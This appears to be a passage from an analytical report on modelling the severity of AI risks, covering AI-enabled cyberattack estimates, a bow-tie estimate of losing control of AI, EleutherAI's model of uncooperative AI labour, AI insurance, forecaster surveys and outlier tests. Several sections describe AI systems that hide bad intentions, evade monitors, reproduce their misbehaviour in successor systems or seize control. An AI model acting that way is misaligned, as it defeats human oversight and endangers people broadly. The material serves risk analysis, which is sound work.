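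The main obstacle to building such a worm is finding what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control without the user clicking on anything. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round, and asked them to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

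The survey ended in January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative because later models are much better at developing exploits.

All these approaches combine records of past attacks with judgement about what AI will change. Estimates of AI misuse therefore rely less on fitted loss curves than is assumed in the hypothesis that method causes the contrast. Halstead and Righetti reached their $100 billion figure by thinking through how an attack works, which modellers of misalignment also do.

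### Loss of control as a scenario

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes the bow-tie among the tools that AI modellers could borrow from other industries. A bow-tie diagram has the event to be avoided in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may prevent the event, and those on the right may limit the harm.

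A preprint from June 2026 uses a bow-tie to estimate the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. One of its six causes, an AI that hides bad intentions, has a starting probability of 20%. Three barriers against it fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, so this cause adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%, to the total. Adding all six causes and simulating the uncertainty gives a median of 12.8%.

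The inputs are judgements drawn from books, surveys and reports, many of which give no number for the input, according to the preprint's notes. The 90% range, 11.3% to 14.4%, is narrow partly because the simulation varies 23 inputs independently, so high and low values largely cancel. About a fifth of the total comes from malicious use rather than misalignment.

The six consequences all score between 7 and 10 on a ten-point severity scale. If they occur independently, the central inputs imply about an 89% chance of no harm and an 11% chance of at least one of these consequences. The gap from 1 to 6 comes from the list of consequences, since no setting of the probabilities could produce an outcome in that range. Adding an AI that controls one company's servers for a month to the list would move some probability into the gap. Similarly, a misuse model that included a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship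 could have a second peak.

The preprint also reports an expected severity of only 1.85, supposedly for cases where people have already lost control, and presents this as a sign that the barriers would limit the harm. But the calculation averages in the roughly 87% of cases where people keep control. Dividing 1.85 by the 12.8% of cases where they lose it gives about 14, which exceeds the ten-point scale because the calculation adds the scores of consequences that can happen at the same time.

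### A model of gradual loss of control

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has a model of loss of control without a single decisive event. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is behaviour that a later, better audit would flag and that tends to reproduce itself in future systems. Once human labour has become negligible, the uncooperative share u changes according to

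u′ = 1.75 × (U/F − u), where U = (1 − f) × [l(1 − u) + ku]

U is the new uncooperative labour and F is all new AI labour. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI, at a rate l that EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work reproduces itself k times as well as cooperative work, and developers find and fix a fraction f of the misbehaviour. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so the same path would take fewer years if progress were faster.

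In the central case, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. Of every 100 units of labour, 25 are uncooperative. These reproduce themselves fully, and leakage of 6.2% from the other 75 adds 4.65 more. Developers catch about 19% of the resulting 29.65 units, which leaves 24. Some of the work they catch is lost, so total new labour is about 96 units, and the 24 uncooperative units are still 25% of it.

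Some of the inputs are based on data. Companies' tests and monitoring suggested that models misbehaved in about 2.5% of cases, and EleutherAI doubled this, assuming that half of misbehaviour goes unseen. Audits of Anthropic's models suggested that the rate of a known kind of misbehaviour halves about every four months. Other inputs are guesses, including the assumptions that k is 1 and that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evading monitors as cooperative AI is at building them.

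Small changes to these inputs greatly change the result. Halving leakage keeps the uncooperative share below 10%, while somewhat more pessimistic settings raise it to 100%. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the share would end up at about 1.5%. When EleutherAI drew uncertain inputs at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs.

Failure in the model is usually smooth, partly because the inputs stay constant. A sudden jump in leakage would produce an abrupt failure. The model is least reliable near the top of the severity scale, where the uncooperative share is large, because its equations don't include uncooperative AI attacking cooperative AI or people diverting resources to stop the uncooperative AI. Fitted loss curves also have no data in that range.

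EleutherAI also measures a share of labour, not harm. If harm rises in proportion to the uncooperative share, the model gives a graded severity curve. If AI systems can seize control once their share passes some threshold, the same runs divide into those that stay below it and those that pass it. The equations don't show which assumption is right, so an analyst would need a separate theory of what uncooperative AI could do with a given amount of power.

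### Insurance without past claims

Insurers already cover some AI systems that have little or no claims history. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. It tests a system before setting a price and pays out if the system later performs worse than agreed. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard.

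The insurer uses test results in place of past claims. Suppose the tests show that an agent makes a costly mistake in one task in 10,000. If a customer runs a million tasks a year and each mistake costs $500, the expected yearly loss is $50,000. The insurer adds its costs and a margin for the chance that real use is riskier than the tests.

A policy also has a maximum payout. If the maximum is $1 million, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster adds at most $1,000 to the expected payout, whether the disaster would cost $1 million or $1 trillion. We can therefore learn almost nothing from premiums about a possible second peak, for either misuse or misalignment.

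Insurers don't seem to separate misuse from misalignment consistently. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard covers both outside attacks on an agent and the agent's own failures. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Intent matters more in conventional cyber insurance. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

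Insurers may worry more about many simultaneous losses than about whether a person or a model intended them. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once. A criminal who found a flaw in a popular model could cause such losses, and so could a misaligned model that many companies used.

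### What forecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked the same people about several kinds of disaster. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). They estimated the chances by 2100 of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

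Extinction is about ten times as large as the smallest catastrophe, so if severity follows a power law between them, the tail exponent is −log₁₀(probability of extinction ÷ probability of catastrophe). The table uses the median forecasts, and its expert figures come from specialists in each risk.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction's share of catastrophe | Implied tail exponent |
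|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 0.60 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.90 |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% | 1.16 |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 1.73 |

Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a catastrophe from nuclear war or engineered pathogens. The experts' forecasts, however, implied that a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was more likely to end in extinction than one from AI. Someone would probably have to release such a pathogen, deliberately or by accident, so a forecast can give a catastrophe a high chance of ending in extinction without assuming a misaligned AI. These comparisons are rough because they divide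 a group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe, and because different experts forecast each risk.

The AI question also combines misuse with misalignment. A pandemic could count towards the AI forecast whether a terrorist used AI to start it or an AI started it for its own purposes. An AI takeover that was permanent but killed no one would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

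None of the forecasts in the table shows a gap in the middle of the severity curve. A heavy-tailed curve that stops when everyone is dead can easily make extinction a quarter of all catastrophes. To find a gap, the tournament would have needed questions about smaller disasters too, such as an AI incident that kills a million people. If forecasters thought such an incident only slightly more likely than one that kills 800 million, that would be good evidence they expect two peaks.

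A later survey by the research group AI Impacts shows how much the wording matters. In 2023 it asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked for the chance of the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The newer survey by Saeri and colleagues can't show whether there is a gap either, because its top severity level is too broad.

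The theories being tested may also have influenced the forecasters. An AI expert who has read Bostrom may expect AI to kill almost nobody or almost everybody, while a superforecaster who starts from the history of war may expect a range of possible death tolls. Their forecasts would then reflect this contrast without being independent evidence for it.

### The worst attack of a century

These forecasts concern the worst outcome over many decades, whereas a fitted terrorism curve describes the sizes of individual attacks. To compare them, an analyst can convert the curve into a forecast of the deadliest attack of a century. If N independent attacks each kill at least ten people, and the tail exponent is k, the chance that the worst kills at least x people is about

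1 − exp[−N × (x/10)^(−k)]

A rate of 166 such attacks a year, close to the one behind Clauset and Woodard's status-quo forecast, would produce 16,600 in a century. With their exponent of 1.4, the median death toll of the century's worst attack would be about 13,000. The table compares this with the result for a much heavier tail and with the 90/1/9 forecast for misalignment.

| Model | Median worst outcome | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths |
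|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 1.4 | 13,000 deaths | 0.17% | 1 in 10 million |
| Power law, exponent 0.7 | 18 million deaths | 99.5% | 4% |
| 90/1/9 forecast (people harmed) | Fewer than 1,000 | 9–10% | 9% |

A power law with an exponent of 0.7 gives a 4% chance of a billion deaths, which is between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures for an AI catastrophe. So a high chance of catastrophe does not by itself imply a second peak. But the same curve makes an attack that kills at least a million people almost certain within the century. If someone expects the worst outcome to be minor but gives a billion deaths a 9% chance, this kind of curve cannot fit both beliefs.

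On this common scale, the power law with exponent 1.4 falls about 16,000-fold between a million deaths and a billion, while the 90/1/9 forecast falls by at most a tenth. The 90/1/9 figures only illustrate what a real two-peaked forecast would look like, so the comparison doesn't show that experts hold one.

### Testing for a separate class of disasters

The physicist Didier Sornette uses "dragon king" for an outlier too large to belong to the power law that fits the smaller cases. Paris is an example, because it is much larger than expected from the sizes of other French cities. A dragon king may come from a different process, such as feedback that keeps damage growing once it passes some point.

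One simple test compares the largest event with the second largest. Under a power law, the chance that the largest is at least R times the size of the second is

R^(−k)

The attacks on New York on 11 September 2001, which Clauset and Woodard counted as one event, killed 2,749 people, about 5.5 times as many as the Sinjar bombing. With an exponent of 1.4, there is a 9% chance that the largest attack would be at least 5.5 times as deadly as the second largest. By this test, 9/11 was not a clear outlier, which is also what Clauset and Woodard found. For the chance to fall to 1%, the largest attack would have to be 27 times as deadly as the second largest, or kill about 74,000 people if 9/11 were the second largest.

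Heavier tails make outliers harder to detect. If the cost of computer worms had a tail exponent of 0.7, a $100 billion worm would be ten times as costly as NotPetya, but the same power law would produce a gap at least that large 20% of the time. A worm would have to cost about $7 trillion before the chance fell to 1%. The test can also miss two very large events of similar size, because the gap between them is small. More elaborate versions therefore compare the few largest events as a group with all the rest.

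Sornette, Spencer Wheatley and Benjamin Sovacool applied such tests to the costs of nuclear accidents. They found that the most expensive accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were too large for the curve that fitted the others. Reactors have barriers that contain most accidents, and damage can grow much further once those barriers fail. Misaligned AI could produce a similar record if developers contained most incidents but could not stop the rest.

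The test was possible for nuclear accidents because the extreme ones had already happened and people had recorded their costs. For misaligned AI, an analyst with a common measure of harm could test whether the Hugging Face attack was unusually severe compared with other agent incidents. A takeover that has never happened can't create a gap between the largest events in the data, so the test would give the same result whether or not a takeover was possible.
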